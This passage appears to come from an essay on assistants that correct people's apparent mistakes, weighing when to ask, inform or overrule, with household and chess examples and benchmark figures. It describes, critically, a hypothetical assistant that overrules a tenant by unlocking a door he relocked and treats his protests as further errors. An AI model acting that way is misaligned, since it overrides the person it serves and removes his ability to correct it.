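The wording of the question matters too. If the assistant only asks, "Do you want me to lock the door?", a man who thinks his keys are in his pocket will say yes. If the question reveals only half of such mistakes, the expected loss from asking rises from 2 to 43.5, which is much worse than leaving the door unlocked. "Your keys are on the kitchen table. Shall I still lock the door?" works better because it gives him the missing fact and leaves the decision to him. It would also help a man who had not thought about getting back in.

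Zhang and colleagues included a similar response in some of their household scenes. When an object has been moved out of the robot's sight, the robot can't fetch it, so the correct action is to tell the person that the object has been moved. But every scene calls for some kind of help, so the benchmark can't test whether a model refrains from helping when no help is needed.

Yin and colleagues found that correct information about the world isn't enough to direct someone else. Sending someone to an object's true location, for example, may not work if they don't know it is there. A simple program that coordinated household tasks by starting from the helpers' beliefs completed 42 of 43. One that started from the objects' true locations completed only 13, and one that began by exploring completed 39. Claude, Gemini and GPT-6.1 Sol all completed at least 92% of these tasks when they could communicate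 and explore, so they can often direct others successfully when the shared goal is known.

The main objection to correcting people is that they may have meant what they did. Armstrong played weak moves against his daughter on purpose, so a chess assistant that replaced them with strong ones would have beaten her against his wishes. The assistant may also be unable to discover its error, because it can treat the person's protests as further mistakes. For example, if the tenant locks the door again by hand, an assistant that models him as forgetful could unlock it again.

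A cost of 40 may also be too low for overruling a man in his own home. If the cost were 400, the assistant should leave the door unlocked without asking only if it was more than 99.5% sure he was making a mistake. Few error models are accurate enough to justify that much confidence, especially for unusual people, whose deliberate choices look most like errors.

Correcting people also removes evidence about what they want. In an example from Chan and colleagues, the best rewards lie near a hole, and a rational person would stay away from the hole whichever reward they preferred. An optimist takes the risk and heads for the reward they value more, which reveals their preference. An assistant that always steered the optimist to safety would never learn which one they preferred.
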